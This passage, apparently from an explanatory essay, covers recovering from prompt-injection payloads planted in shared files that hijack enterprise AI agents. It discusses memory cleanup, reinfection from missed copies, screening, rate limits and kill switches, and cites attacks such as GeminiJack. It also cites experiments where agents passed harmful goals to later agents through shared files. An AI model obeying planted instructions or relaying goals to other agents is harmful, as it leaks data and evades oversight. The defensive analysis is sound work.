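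Staff could delete everything derived from the poisoned entry, if the system records which memories came from which sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LinEra that does this. How much the agent loses depends on how much text goes into each memory. When a model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. A company that expects to need such clean-ups should therefore keep its agents' memories small and separate.

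Restoring the whole memory from a snapshot is simpler. A snapshot from before the agent first read the file contains nothing derived from the payload, but the agent loses everything legitimate it has learned since. Lin and colleagues add that a restored memory must respect later deletions and changes of access. Otherwise the agent might recover a confidential note that someone had deleted.

### Agents that are hijacked again

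A clean agent can go back to work and open a carrier that the search missed. Suppose staff remove the original file and 57 of its 60 copies, and agents read each of the three remaining copies ten times a week. That makes 30 reads a week, the same number as the original file had in the worked example. If agents obey on 2% of those reads, the company can again expect 0.6 hijacks a week.

The true figure could be much higher, because this payload has already worked. If it worked on half of the agents that read it, as proven attacks on Claude and GPT models did in the Gray Swan reruns, the three copies would cause 15 hijacks a week.

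It is therefore safer to finish the search before restarting the agents. If the company can't wait, it could first restart agents that have no write access and no way to send data out. If one of these agents were hijacked, it would harm its own user but could not spread the payload.

Switching off the agents' memory would not remove the risk either. In experiments cited by Lin and colleagues, researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory tool, but some agents still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

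### Buying time

Staff may need days for this work, while an agent can send an email in seconds. A company can slow an attack in the meantime, but there is little direct evidence of how much each measure helps against poisoned files.

Screening the most widely read files first makes the best use of limited staff. Suppose a store has 10,000 files, 200 of which account for 60% of agents' reads, and staff can check 200 files a day. Checking those 200 first would cover 60% of reads on the first day, compared with about 2% if staff chose files at random. This order could miss a rarely read file aimed at the finance director, so staff should also prioritize the files that the most powerful agents read.

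Delaying the indexing of outside files gives the company time to discover an attack before agents can retrieve them. If a supplier's new file is held for two days and the company learns on the second day that the supplier's account was hacked, no agent will have retrieved the file. If nobody notices until the eleventh day, the delay only shortens the exposure from eleven days to nine. The delay also prevents agents from answering questions about this morning's email. It has to cover edits to existing files too, because Copilot otherwise picks them up immediately. It doesn't help when a user gives an agent the file directly.

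A limit on actions per hour caps the damage until someone responds. If n agents are hijacked, each may take r actions an hour, and staff need t hours to stop them, then

maximum number of actions = n × r × t.

If 30 agents can each send ten emails an hour, they can send at most 900 in three hours. A joint limit of 50 emails an hour for all agents that have recently read Projects would reduce that to 150, but it could block legitimate mail on a busy day. Such limits work better against phishing or mass deletion than against theft, because one email can carry an entire customer list. To slow theft, the company also has to limit how much data the agents can send.

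Finally, a company can prepare a switch that stops all agents from reading a chosen folder while employees keep their access. OpenAI recommends a similar emergency control for disabling a risky tool or a whole deployment. If an agent reads files with its user's permissions, the document store must be able to tell the agent's requests from the user's. It can do so if the access token identifies both. Staff can use the switch on suspicion alone because they can reverse it within minutes. It does not affect agents that have already read the poisoned file, or products that search their own copy of the folder.

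### Harm that can be undone

Edits are usually the easiest harm to repair. If the reporting agent wrote false figures into Finance, staff can restore the previous version, as long as the company kept one and the agent could not delete it. Staff also have to find out what people did with the false figures, because correcting the spreadsheet does not cancel an order that a manager placed based on them. Similarly, restoring an agent's memory does not take back messages or payments the agent has already sent.

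A company may be able to recover a payment if the bank acts quickly. It can also make some stolen information useless, for example by changing a password or disabling a download link like those in the Copilot Cowork attack. But an attacker may already have used the password or downloaded the files, so staff also have to check the logs for that.

Leaked salaries, medical records and merger plans have no comparable fix. Once a stranger has read them, the company can only warn the people affected and prevent further leaks. In the GeminiJack attack, the data left while the employee was reading an ordinary answer about budgets, so even a response within minutes would have come too late to protect that employee's data.

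The infection view is therefore most convincing about spread and damage to files, where a company with good records can still recover after the first hijack. It is much less convincing about theft, because one agent may do all the harm before anyone knows that the poisoned file exists. Information that the company can't risk leaking has to be protected before an agent opens the file, for example by denying the agent access to that information or any way to send it out.
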